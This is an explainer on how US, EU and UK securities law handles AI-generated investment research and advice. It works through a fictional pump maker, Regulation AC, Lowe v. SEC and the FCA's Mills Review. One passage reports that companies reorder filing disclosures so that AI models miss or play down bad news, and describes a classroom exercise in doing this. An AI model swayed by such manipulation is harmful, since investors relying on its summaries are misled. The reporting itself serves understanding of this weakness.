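# Disclosure rules for AI-generated investment research and advice

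## What is an AI-generated investment report, and who regulates it?

An AI-generated investment report is a research note or a piece of investment advice whose text and conclusions come mainly from an AI system, with or without human review. Securities law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires banks, brokerage firms and advisers to disclose certain facts with their opinions, such as any financial interest they have in the company under discussion. Legislators and regulators wrote most of those duties with human analysts and advisers in mind.

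The AI system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. The model can't access current share prices on its own, so developers connect it to software that fetches data, does arithmetic and sends out the result. This sequence of steps is called a pipeline.

Northmere Pumps, a fictional American maker of industrial pumps, serves as an example here. Its shares trade in New York, Frankfurt and London at the equivalent of $40. A brokerage group with offices in all three cities publishes a four-page note on Northmere with a "buy" rating and a price target of $52, the price the group expects the shares to reach within twelve months. The group calculates the target by applying a multiple of 20, roughly what investors pay per dollar of earnings at similar companies, to forecast earnings of $2.60 per share. The group's investment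 bankers want to manage Northmere's next sale of new shares.

### From company filing to finished note

*DSA* (Zhu and Shi, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline that writes stock reports for six markets, including the United States, Japan and mainland China. For a report on Northmere, the software would first collect the latest annual report, which American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-K, together with recent share prices, company announcements and news. Any of these can be unavailable, so DSA attaches labels such as "missing", "stale" or "estimated" to its blocks of evidence and passes the labels to the model with the data. Without the labels, a model that never received Northmere's last quarterly figures might write as if the quarter had been uneventful.

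A filing that does arrive can still mislead. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try this as a class exercise. They may reorder a disclosure's paragraphs but not rewrite them. Reordering can work because some models are less likely to pick up information in the middle of a long document.

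The next step is calculation. DSA computes price indicators before the model receives anything. Other designs leave more of the work to agents, which are language models given a set task and the tools to carry it out. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), one agent analyses a company's annual and quarterly filings, while another uses past prices and trading volumes to assess whether the shares look reasonably priced. In the Northmere note, the decisive calculation is $2.60 times 20, and the hard part is choosing those two numbers.

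The pipeline then drafts the report. In DSA's simpler mode, one model writes it from the assembled evidence. In its more elaborate mode, separate agents give opinions on price movements, news and risks. Another agent receives those opinions, with a summary of where they disagree, and chooses "buy", "hold" or "sell". A final risk step can lower that rating, even from "buy" to "sell", but can never raise it. Northmere's "buy" would thus be one agent's rating that the risk step left unchanged.

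Automated checks vary widely. DSA tests whether the draft has the required structure, which catches a missing section but not a false sentence. *MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for business market research, a neighbouring field. One agent writes, another suggests improvements over several rounds, and a third compares several finished reports and returns only the best. A reader of that report could not tell how much the discarded versions differed from it.

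DSA can run on a schedule and send its reports to a browser, a desktop program or a messaging service. It can also store some of the evidence behind a report, but Zhu and Shi acknowledge that this record is incomplete. It does not guarantee an exact replay of every exchange with the model or tie each sentence to a source. All 1,457 software checks in their selected set passed. Zhu and Shi acknowledge that these results show the code behaves as specified, but are not evidence that the reports are good.

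None of DSA's five stages is a human review, though a firm can add one. The banks that have publicly described their systems generally keep an analyst in a central role.

### What the banks have described

*Deutsche Bank delivers AI-powered financial research with DB Lumina* (Sommerfeld and Velez, 2025) gives the fullest description of a bank's AI research tool. One author works for the bank and the other for Google, which supplies the models, so the article is also an advertisement. DB Lumina went live in September 2024 and had around 5,000 users a year later. It splits company filings and the bank's own past research into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst types a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the language model, which drafts an answer with citations the analyst can open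 and check. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Analysts told the bank that the tool saves them 30 to 45 minutes on the template for an earnings note and up to two hours on a research report. Savings of that size suggest that the tool helps analysts draft reports more than it writes reports itself. But Sommerfeld and Velez want the system to move from answering questions to providing analysis and recommendations.

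UBS uses AI at more stages of producing research. According to Celent's *AI Powered Analyst* (2026), an award sheet that relies on the bank's own information, UBS analysts have 20 AI uses built into their daily work. In late 2024, UBS introduced a tool that drafts a first reading of a company's results, and in early 2025 it began sending clients videos with computer-generated presenters. The research department issues more than 60,000 publications a year, but Celent doesn't say how many of them a model drafted. Celent lists more consistent "disclosure tagging" among the benefits, so UBS seems to apply AI to the disclosures as well as to the main text of its reports.

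Elsewhere the tools are moving closer to clients. Deutsche Bank (2026) announced in August that it had helped Google Cloud design a Financial Research Agent, which generates client briefings and financial analyses. Its first users are bankers who serve medium-sized German companies, and they receive material to prepare for conversations rather than published research. A month earlier Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reported that large American banks were using autonomous agents in trading, treasury and wealth management, with advisory work next.

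In these accounts, the large banks describe documents that people and software write together, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. No bank describes publishing a rating or price target that a model chose. DSA does choose a rating, and anyone can download the software, so a hobbyist can already produce a fully automatic note.

### Research for many readers, advice for one

Investment research is analysis of a security or its issuer that goes to many readers, who could base an investment decision on it. The Northmere note is research because a pension fund and a retired teacher receive the same four pages. A personal recommendation is advice that a firm presents as suitable for one person or bases on that person's circumstances. A message in the brokerage group's app advising the retired teacher to put a tenth of her savings into Northmere, based on her age and other holdings,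 would be a personal recommendation.

The SEC's *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor alert last reviewed in 2010, explains that analysts generally do not act as the reader's financial adviser or consider the reader's situation. Among humans, different people usually write research and give personal advice. With software, the difference between the two can be as small as a few lines about the client in the prompt. Robo-advisers, which give personal advice through software with little or no human contact, existed before language models. Separate legal tests determine which regulatory regime applies to a given document.

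Both kinds of document have long carried disclosure duties, in both cases largely because the reader cannot check the work. A reader of the Northmere note sees the $52 target and perhaps a paragraph of reasoning. If the right multiple were 16 instead of 20, the target would be $41.60 and there would be almost no case for buying, but few readers have the data or the time to find that out. Even the rating can be misread because, as the SEC warns, terms such as "buy" and "hold" can mean different things at different firms.

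A report's author may also be biased from the start. A brokerage firm that hopes to manage a company's share sale has a motive to please that company, and a favorable report can bring in commissions by encouraging clients to trade. Analysts may also own shares in the companies they cover. The SEC notes that a conflict of interest does not make a recommendation wrong, but that readers should know about the conflict when they weigh the recommendation. The same concern applies more directly to personal advice, since the client may act on it without seeking a second opinion.

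### Who regulates whom

In the United States, a firm's regulators depend on what type of firm it is. The SEC, a federal agency, issues and enforces rules and oversees the inspection of brokers and advisers, according to its *Investor Bulletin* on the agency's organisation. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, also answers to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that works under SEC supervision and examines each member firm at least once every four years. FINRA's authority covers only broker-dealers and the people who work for them.

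An investment adviser is a person or firm that earns fees by advising others about securities. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must put their interests first. Advisers register with the SEC or a state authority using Form ADV. Part 2A of the form is the brochure, a plain-English description of the adviser's services, fees, methods, conflicts and risks that every client must receive. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on Form ADV, the brochure has 18 items, which all advisers must answer in the same order and under the same headings so that clients can compare advisers.

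In the European Union, banks and brokers that publish research or give advice answer mainly to national authorities, such as BaFin in Germany and the AMF in France. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts common standards and presses these authorities to apply them in the same way. It directly supervises only a few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies (ESMA, 2025).

The two most relevant EU laws are the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and the Market Abuse Regulation. MiFID II governs how firms that provide investment services organise themselves and treat their clients, and requires them to act in the client's best interest. ESMA (2024) expects firms to meet the same requirements when they use AI to serve retail clients. The Market Abuse Regulation bans insider dealing and market manipulation, and requires those who produce or spread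 investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. The Northmere note is an investment recommendation under this law, which defines the term as information that suggests an investment strategy and is intended for the public or for distribution channels.

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation and carried much of MiFID II into domestic rules. A single body, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), makes conduct rules, authorises firms and takes action against those that break them. It regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms, covering both research and personal advice.

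So the brokerage group would be accountable to FINRA and the SEC in New York, BaFin in Frankfurt and the FCA in London for the same four-page Northmere note.

### Five things a rule can require

"Disclosure" can refer to several different kinds of statement, and people often confuse them when debating AI. The table lists each one with an example of what it might add to the Northmere note.

| Subject of the disclosure | What the reader learns | Example for Northmere |
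|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Which person or firm answers for the conclusion | The name of the analyst and of the brokerage group |
| Method | The data, models and assumptions behind the conclusion | Earnings of $2.60 per share, a multiple of 20, and the dates of the filings |
| Conflicts | What the author or the firm may gain if readers act on it | The group wants to manage Northmere's next share sale |
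| AI use | Whether AI produced the document, and how far | A language model drafted the text and proposed the rating; an analyst reviewed both |
| Limits and risks | What could make the conclusion wrong | Pump orders may fall, and the latest quarterly figures did not reach the model |

A firm can satisfy one row without satisfying the others. The sentence "AI helped to prepare this note" is an AI-use disclosure, but a reader would still not know about the multiple of 20 or the hoped-for share sale. A firm could also make a full method disclosure by setting out every assumption in the note, without mentioning that a model chose them. An AI-use disclosure can also be false. When a firm makes untrue or unsupported claims about its use of AI, regulators call it AI-washing.

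Form ADV already requires several of the relevant disclosures. One item in its brochure covers both the adviser's methods of analysis and the risk of loss, and other items cover conflicts. Most of the disclosure about who is responsible for the advice is in a supplement, Part 2B, which covers the individuals who formulate a client's advice and deal with the client directly, or who make investment decisions on the client's behalf. For each of them, the firm must give formal education after high school, business experience for the past five years, any material disciplinary history, and a supervisor's name and telephone number. A firm whose advice comes from a language model could provide the supervisor's details, but the other entries are written for a human being.

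## When does an AI-written report count as regulated research or advice?

The same text of the Northmere note can legally count as research, personal advice or neither, depending mainly on who receives it, whether it takes account of the recipient's circumstances, and what business its publisher is in. Whether a person or a machine wrote it rarely matters, so using AI brings no general exemption. But an AI pipeline can move a text from one legal category to another far more cheaply than a human office could.

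### Advisers and publishers in American law

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser broadly. The definition covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, "either directly or through publications or writings", on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. It also covers anyone who issues reports on securities for compensation as part of a regular business. On its own, this definition would apply to a hobbyist who runs DSA, the open-source pipeline, every Monday and sells the reports for $10 a month.

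Congress narrowed the definition of an adviser with exclusions. A broker-dealer is excluded if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for the advice. This exclusion lets the brokerage group publish the Northmere note in New York without registering as an adviser. Another exclusion covers the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

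The leading case on the publisher's exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company and had convictions for offences that included misappropriating a client's funds and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any adviser. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks, the main one with between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion, so Lowe could publish them without registering.

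The Court read the exclusion as requiring a publication to be bona fide and to have general and regular circulation. A bona fide, or genuine, publication offers disinterested commentary rather than promotion. General and regular circulation means that the public can buy the publication and that the publisher does not time issues to market events. Lowe's main newsletter was supposed to appear twice a month, but only eight issues came out in 15 months. The Court still counted it as regular because nothing suggested such timing. The Court also concluded from the Act's history that Congress mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice. The newsletters qualified for the exclusion because they contained no advice tailored to a specific portfolio or a client's particular needs. An adviser cannot use the exclusion for publications that it sends out as a normal part of serving its clients.

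Lowe's criminal record made no difference, because "bona fide" describes the publication, not its publisher. By the same reasoning, using a language model to write a newsletter should not make it less bona fide. The hobbyist could qualify if nobody pays for favourable ratings and every subscriber receives the same reports each Monday. A pipeline that sends a report whenever a share price jumps would be less likely to qualify, since the Court said the exclusion does not cover bulletins issued in response to market activity. Invented figures could also weaken the case for exclusion, as the Court noted that nobody had accused Lowe's newsletters of containing false information.

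### Research reports and recommendations from brokers

Regulation AC, which the SEC adopted in 2003, sets a separate definition for broker-dealers. A research report is a written or electronic communication that analyses a security or issuer and provides enough information to base an investment decision on. The Northmere note plainly meets this definition because it contains a forecast, a multiple and a price target. A bare list of fifty pump makers' share prices would not. The broker-dealer must include an analyst certification with any research report. This is a clear and prominent statement by the analyst that the report reflects the analyst's own views.

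FINRA's research rule has a similar definition for shares, but it excludes communications sent to fewer than 15 people. That exception made little difference when a human analyst had to write each note. But a pipeline could send each of 10,000 customers a slightly different version of the Northmere note, and on a literal reading each version would have one recipient and fall outside the rule. FINRA could respond that the 10,000 versions are one report, and the wording of the exception doesn't settle how different they would have to be to count as separate reports.

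Personalising a note can take it out of the research rules, but a broker's message urging a particular customer to buy would probably be regulated as a recommendation. Under Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule from 2019, a broker-dealer that makes a recommendation to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. The SEC and FINRA have no fixed definition of a recommendation. They consider whether the customer could reasonably take the message as a call to act, and a message tailored to the individual is more likely to qualify.

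### The exemption for internet advisers

American law already treats software output as investment advice when the software works from a client's personal information. The clearest example is the exemption for internet advisers, which the SEC created in 2002 and tightened in 2024. Smaller advisers, generally those managing less than $100 million, must normally register with a state and are barred from registering with the SEC. The exemption lets firms that advise online register with the SEC instead, so they are still regulated.

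Since the amendment, a firm qualifies only if it runs, at all times, a website or app that gives ongoing advice to more than one client. Software must generate the advice from personal information that each client supplies through the website or app. The SEC removed the old rule's allowance for advising up to 14 clients by other means.

Under this exemption, staff may explain how the software works but may not write or alter the advice for an individual client. A small firm that hired someone to correct the app's advice on Northmere before clients saw it could therefore lose its SEC registration. Most proposals for safer AI advice call for more human review, which the exemption gives small firms a reason to avoid.

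### The European Union's two definitions

Under MiFID II, investment advice means giving a client a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. It must concern a particular instrument, as a recommendation to buy, sell or hold Northmere shares does. A recommendation made only to the public is not personal.

A firm can make a recommendation personal just by presenting it as suitable for the client, and language models readily phrase recommendations that way. If the retired teacher read in the brokerage group's app that Northmere was "right for you", she would have received a personal recommendation even if the model had never received her age or holdings. According to the recitals to the detailed MiFID II rules, a recommendation sent only online can still be personal, for example in an email to a specific person.

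The Market Abuse Regulation's definition of an investment recommendation is wider. It includes explicit and implicit suggestions, and any opinion on the present or future price of a security, so the $52 target would count even if the note never used the word "buy". It also covers people without a financial licence. An indirect proposal is enough if it comes from a bank, an investment firm, an independent analyst or anyone else whose main business is producing recommendations, while text from other people counts only if it directly proposes a particular investment decision. A hobbyist who posts a DSA report with a "buy" rating on Northmere therefore makes an investment recommendation and takes on the duties that come with it.

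A chatbot's answer to a single user may be neither a personal recommendation nor an investment recommendation. Suppose a user in Frankfurt asks whether Northmere is a good investment, and the model replies that the shares are cheap and worth buying. If the answer uses no facts about the user and is not presented as suitable for them, it is not a personal recommendation. It may not be an investment recommendation either, because that definition requires information intended for the public or for distribution channels, and only one person sees the answer. If the user then posts the answer on social media, they could become responsible for it as an investment recommendation.

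### The British boundary and targeted support

The United Kingdom inherited both European definitions, but applies a different test to people without authorisation. Under the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, a business needs authorisation to advise investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most authorised firms have counted as giving this advice only when they make a personal recommendation, but businesses without authorisation still face the original, wider test. An unauthorised website can therefore break the law by publishing a general tip on Northmere that an authorised broker could send to all its customers.

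British law also has an exclusion for periodicals and news services, but it is narrower than the American one. It applies only if the publication's principal purpose is not to advise on investments or lead readers to buy or sell them. A newspaper with a weekly share tip can qualify, but the hobbyist's Monday reports and a newsletter like Lowe's, which existed to recommend stocks, probably could not.

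Information that explains an investment without judging its merits is guidance, which needs no authorisation. Targeted support, a category between guidance and personal advice, was added in April 2026. It lets an authorised firm with the right permission suggest a course of action to a group of customers who share certain characteristics, without assessing each customer in full. For example, a firm might suggest that people with large amounts of cash consider a type of investment fund. A tip on a single share such as Northmere fits targeted support poorly, because it is hard to define a group for whom that share is the sensible choice.

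Targeted support depends on the firm treating the customer as a member of a group. A language model with access to a customer's accounts can easily mention her mortgage or her other shares, and its suggestion starts to look like a personal recommendation. The software company Aveni reports that an official review, discussed below, asked the FCA to monitor whether it could later adjust targeted support to allow more individual use of AI.

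The FCA is also making it easier to give personal advice on narrow questions. New rules on limited-scope advice about pensions and savings take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). In *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026), the FCA predicts that firms will offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people. Limited-scope advice is still personal advice, so it would remain regulated if a firm automated it.

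### One note, four deliveries

The table applies these tests to the same analysis of Northmere in four situations. In the first, an unlicensed publisher sells it in a weekly newsletter that anyone can buy. In the second, the brokerage group mails it to all its customers. In the third, the group's app tailors it to the retired teacher's portfolio. In the fourth, a general-purpose chatbot produces it in reply to a question from a member of the public.

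| Delivery | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public newsletter | Publisher's exclusion, if the newsletter is disinterested, impersonal and regular | Investment recommendation | Investment recommendation; the publisher also needs authorisation if the newsletter's main purpose is to give tips |
| Broker's mailing | Research report | Investment recommendation; also investment research if the broker presents it as objective | Investment recommendation; not personal advice |
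| App that fits it to one portfolio | Recommendation if a broker-dealer provides it; investment advice if an adviser does | Personal recommendation | Personal recommendation |
| General-purpose chatbot | Unsettled: perhaps a publisher for general answers, much less likely for tailored ones | Possibly neither for a general answer; may be a personal recommendation if tailored | Outside regulation according to the FCA; critics dispute this |

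A lawyer could give the brokerage group or the publisher fairly firm answers about the newsletter, the mailing and the app, and AI authorship would hardly affect those answers. The chatbot is harder to classify because its provider does not hold itself out as a financial firm and the chatbot's answers range from general information to advice on a whole portfolio.

### Is a chatbot a publisher?

A company that offers a chatbot in the United States could argue that it is a publisher under *Lowe*. Anyone can subscribe to the chatbot on the same terms, and unless Northmere or its bankers pay the company, the chatbot's answer about Northmere is as disinterested as Lowe's newsletters were. The U.S. Supreme Court favoured a broad reading of the publisher exclusion because Congress did not want to license the press, and it noted that the Act repeatedly refers to "clients" rather than "subscribers".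 Two strangers who ask whether Northmere is a good investment, without giving any other information, may receive much the same text. If a newsletter can print that text without registering, it is fair to ask why a company that offers a chatbot should have to register.

The requirement of general circulation is a difficulty for the company because each answer usually has a single reader, even though the chatbot is available to everyone. The Court thought that publications sold in an open market did not carry the dangers of fraud and overreaching that come with personal communication, plausibly because rivals, journalists and other subscribers can all read a newsletter and expose a bad tip. They can't do the same for an answer that only the user sees. The company has a better argument on regularity. The Court was worried about tipsters who choose when to send a bulletin, but the timing of a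 chatbot's answer depends on when the user asks.

Tailoring is a more serious problem for the publisher argument. Suppose the retired teacher types that she is 67, holds mostly bonds and wonders whether to put a tenth of her savings into Northmere. An answer that uses those facts is attuned to a specific portfolio, which the Court found Lowe's newsletters were not. The company might respond that it supplies the same software to everyone, but the Court examined the newsletters' content and circulation, and the equivalent here is the answer the teacher receives.

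The telephone hotline in the *Lowe* litigation is a useful comparison for a chatbot that gives tailored answers, but it is not a precedent. Lowe advertised that subscribers could call it for current information. The trial court banned Lowe from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. Lowe did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalised advice, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

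Publishing online does not change the test. According to a comment in a securities bill before the Maine Legislature, internet publishers can use the equivalent state exclusion only if their publication is bona fide and has general and regular circulation. The comment cites *SEC v. Park* (2000), in which the operator of a stock-tip website argued that his advice was not personalised. The federal court refused to dismiss the SEC's complaint, which alleged that the website was not bona fide.

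The publisher argument is therefore reasonable for general answers and weak for tailored ones. One conversation can include both kinds of answer, because the teacher may not mention her bonds until her third question. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could tailor an answer even when the question contains nothing personal.

Losing the exclusion would not automatically make the company an investment adviser. It would still have to be in the business of advising on securities for compensation, and it could argue that its business is selling a general assistant. SEC staff guidance from 1987 makes that argument difficult, because advice need not be the company's main activity or carry a separate fee, and giving specific advice more than rarely can be enough. A popular chatbot that answers questions about individual shares every day could easily meet that standard.

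If the SEC tried to require registration, it would face the constitutional question that the Court avoided in 1985. Three justices thought that the Act covered Lowe, but that the First Amendment prevented the SEC from banning his newsletters. Justice White, writing for the three, distinguished publishing newsletters from the work of a professional who handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client. A tailored answer looks more like that work than a newsletter does, but *Lowe* doesn't settle whether producing one amounts to exercising judgment for a client.

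### What the SEC has left open

In a speech on 3 February 2026, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division responsible for investment funds and advisers, suggested that investors could put questions to a language model trained on a fund's documents and receive answers in plain English. According to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), Daly acknowledged unresolved questions about whether such a tool would count as marketing or investment advice, whether it would require registration, how it would be supervised, and who would be responsible for a wrong answer.

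If an AI tool is marketing, the firm's main duty is to avoid misleading statements, but if the tool gives advice, the firm owes the investor a fiduciary duty. Answering a question about a fund's fees only requires a fact from the fund's documents, whereas telling a 67-year-old whether to buy the fund is advice. The firm could instruct the model to refuse questions that call for advice, but it would then be relying on the model to recognise such questions every time.

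Responsibility for an error is also hard to assign. The error could come from a fund document, the software that retrieved the wrong passage or the model itself, and a different company might have supplied each. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that Daly thought that fear of liability was slowing AI adoption but that the problem "should not be insurmountable". Daly invited firms to propose pilot programmes and to request no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a described practice.

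Daly had also raised the choice between marketing and advice in an earlier speech, according to Vigilant's *SEC Outlook*. A no-action letter could settle the question for one firm's tool, but it would do little for general-purpose chatbots, whose developers have no obvious reason to ask the SEC for permission while they consider themselves outside its rules.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

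British regulators have examined the position of general-purpose chatbots more directly. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to study how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills found the overall framework sound, and the firms and groups that responded wanted help applying the existing rules to AI rather than a new system.

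Mills was less confident about the boundary of regulation. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, while about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Many do not realise they would have no formal route to compensation. Mills warned that such tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Mills was also concerned that recommendations that adapt over time may start to resemble regulated advice.

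The review calls what general-purpose models already provide "advice-like support". Aveni describes this as highly personalised output that would count as regulated advice if it were inside the regulatory boundary. That description is odd because British law regulates activities, so output that meets the legal definition of advice should already be inside the boundary if a business provides it.

Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the regulator's position on general-purpose AI deserves serious scrutiny, while accepting that there are legal complications. The wording of the 2001 Order gives this argument some force, because an unauthorised chatbot company faces the wider test, under which even an untailored opinion on the merits of Northmere shares can be advice. The FCA could answer that a general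 software company is not carrying on the business of giving investment advice, but that becomes harder to defend as more people use its product for investment advice.

Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose models within three to six months. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the review should cover how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law to the government or keep its current approach. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that Mills did not propose extending the regulatory boundary immediately. In the longer term, Mills wanted the FCA to seek stronger powers over technology suppliers and over designated activities, which it can regulate without licensing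 every company that performs them.

The FCA has so far kept to its position. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports the regulator's view that general-purpose chatbots are unregulated, while tools built to give financial advice would probably need authorisation. The purpose of the product matters more than the content of an answer. A chatbot and a specialist app could give the teacher the same advice on Northmere, but probably only the app's provider would need authorisation. In the FCA's survey of younger investors and would-be investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected access to compensation if the advice went wrong.

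In October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers to financial answers. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA set no deadline. It also reports that the regulator was folding six of Mills's seven recommendations into existing work, without naming the seventh. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out campaigning for new AI legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This makes a recommendation to change the law the least likely, for now, of the three outcomes Mills described. Mills's six months end on 6 January 2027.

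Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) summarises the FCA's November expectations for products that can act on a user's behalf. Technology companies must assess for themselves whether their product gives regulated advice or arranges investments, and may have to repeat the assessment when they add functions. An app that only displays Northmere's accounts could therefore need a licence if an update lets it recommend the shares and place the order.

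## Who answers for a report that no person wrote?

When the brokerage group publishes the Northmere note in New York, a person has to vouch for it. Regulation AC, the SEC rule that requires analyst certification, defines a research analyst as "any natural person" with primary responsibility for preparing a report's content. That person must certify that the report's views are their own and state whether any of their pay relates to those views. If some does, they must give its source, amount and purpose, and warn that it could influence the recommendation. A broker-dealer that distributes the note without these statements breaks the rule.

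The SEC wrote the rule because some analysts did not believe what they published. *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), the release that adopted the rule, cites a settled case against the brokerage firm Robertson Stephens, in which the SEC found that one of the firm's analysts had issued recommendations that contradicted the analyst's private opinions. The certification therefore tests whether analysts believe what they publish, so an analyst who believes a poorly reasoned forecast can sign it.

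The certification covers the analysis as well as the rating, so a rating that contradicts the analysis could make the certification false. A pipeline can easily produce that mismatch. DSA's final risk step can downgrade "buy" to "sell", and if nobody rewrites the text, the report could give Northmere a "sell" rating followed by four pages of reasons to buy it.

FINRA's rules are also written for human analysts. Rule 2241 on stock research, which the SEC (2015) approved, defines a research analyst as a person associated with the firm. Analysts must generally register with FINRA and pass exams on financial analysis and regulation. A language model might pass the exams, but FINRA can't suspend it or bar it from the industry. When FINRA proposed Rule 2241, it also proposed an exception to the qualification requirement for staff whose main job isn't research (SEC 2014). An engineer who maintains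 an AI research pipeline and occasionally signs its notes might try to use that exception.

### Three ways to deal with a model's view

Suppose the pipeline chose the multiple of 20, wrote the Northmere note and rated the shares "buy", and nobody at the brokerage group had an opinion about the company beforehand. An analyst could adopt the note's conclusions as their own, the firm could sign in its own name, or the firm could argue that Regulation AC does not apply.

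Adoption is the easiest to reconcile with the rule. Regulation AC does not specify where a personal view must come from, and senior analysts already sign reports that juniors helped write. If an analyst compares Northmere with its competitors and concludes that 20 is a fair multiple, that view is the analyst's own, even though it first came from a model.

The harder condition to meet is primary responsibility for the content. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Regulation Analyst Certification* (2005) covers a supervisor who changes a report so much that its analyst can no longer certify it. The supervisor may sign instead, but only if primarily responsible for preparing the content. Someone who skims a finished AI-generated report and clicks "approve" would struggle to meet that condition, and may have no view on the shares.

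The staff also require the analyst to certify the final version, and to recertify after a material change such as a new rating. An analyst who signed the Northmere note before DSA's risk step ran could have certified a different report from the one customers received. When an analyst dictates a certification to an assistant, the staff expect the firm to keep a record, made at the time, showing that the analyst authorised it. By the same logic, a pipeline should not automatically paste the usual certification into every note.

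The SEC set a precedent in 2003 for having the firm sign a report. Two commenters, the broker Charles Schwab and the Securities Industry Association, told the SEC that research from quantitative models may not reflect any analyst's views and asked it to leave such research out of the rule. Instead, the SEC decided that when a report has no identified analyst because it comes from the firm's quantitative or technical model, the firm itself may certify that the report accurately reflects the model.

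Anyone can check that statement when the model is a simple formula, because earnings of $2.60 times 20 always make $52. But a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the group ran its pipeline 100 times on the same Northmere data and got 70 "buy" ratings and 30 "hold" ratings, it is unclear whether a note with only a "buy" rating would accurately reflect the model. The group could solve this by choosing a method in advance, such as publishing the majority rating along with the split. It would also need better records than DSA's, which do not guarantee an exact replay. The SEC was also writing about the firm's own model, whereas a bank often rents its language model from a technology company and knows little about how that company trained it.

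The firm would also have to certify that no part of its compensation relates, even indirectly, to the recommendation. A salaried analyst can often certify this truthfully, but the brokerage group may not be able to, because a "buy" rating could help it win work on Northmere's next share sale. An analyst with such a conflict may still publish if they disclose it, but the 2003 release contains no equivalent wording for firms.

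The SEC added that if an analyst's pay depends on how well the model performs, it treats the report as expressing the analyst's subjective views through the model's design, and the analyst must certify it. A pipeline's designer who gets a bonus for good stock picks could therefore have to certify its reports. This works for a formula the designer understands, but it works badly for a language model, because the designer may be as surprised as anyone by the opinion it produces on Northmere.

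The wording of Regulation AC gives some support to the argument that the rule does not apply. It covers a report "prepared by a research analyst", and if no natural person was primarily responsible for the content, there was no research analyst. But when Schwab and the Securities Industry Association asked for much the same result in 2002, the SEC allowed a different signature instead of granting an exemption. It also warned that a firm cannot avoid certification by removing the analysts' names from a report. Someone usually chose which companies the pipeline covers and wrote its instructions, so the SEC could look for a responsible person among the people who did that work. A firm that won the argument would still gain little, because the laws against securities fraud would apply to the report.

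A more practical way to publish without a signature is to buy the report. A broker-dealer needs no certification for research from an independent outside provider if the two share no officers or employees and the broker-dealer has policies against influencing the research. According to SEC staff, the exemption does not apply if the broker-dealer sells the research under its own brand. The group might therefore distribute an AI company's note on Northmere, labelled as that company's work, without anyone certifying it. But the exemption refers to an outside research analyst, who must also be a natural person.

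Adoption is the best of the three answers for a bank whose analysts do substantial work on each note. If the pipeline is fully automatic, the firm's signature reflects what happened more accurately than an analyst's would, provided the firm first defines what counts as the model's view.

### Names and job titles in Europe

EU Delegated Regulation 2016/958, which fills in the details of the Market Abuse Regulation, requires an investment recommendation to show the name and job title of each natural person involved in producing it, and the name of the firm they work for. It does not require anyone to declare that they believe the recommendation. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

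"Involved" is a lower standard than "primarily responsible", so an analyst who spent two minutes on the Northmere note could accurately be named on the Frankfurt version, while the same analyst's certification in New York might be false. The engineer who wrote the pipeline's instructions arguably belongs on the list too. If no individual was involved, the list would be empty, but the reader would still learn which firm produced the note. Responsibility would also stay with the firm under ESMA's view that management remains responsible when a firm uses AI, and under India's rule that a firm is solely responsible for the AI tools it uses.

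### Approval before publication

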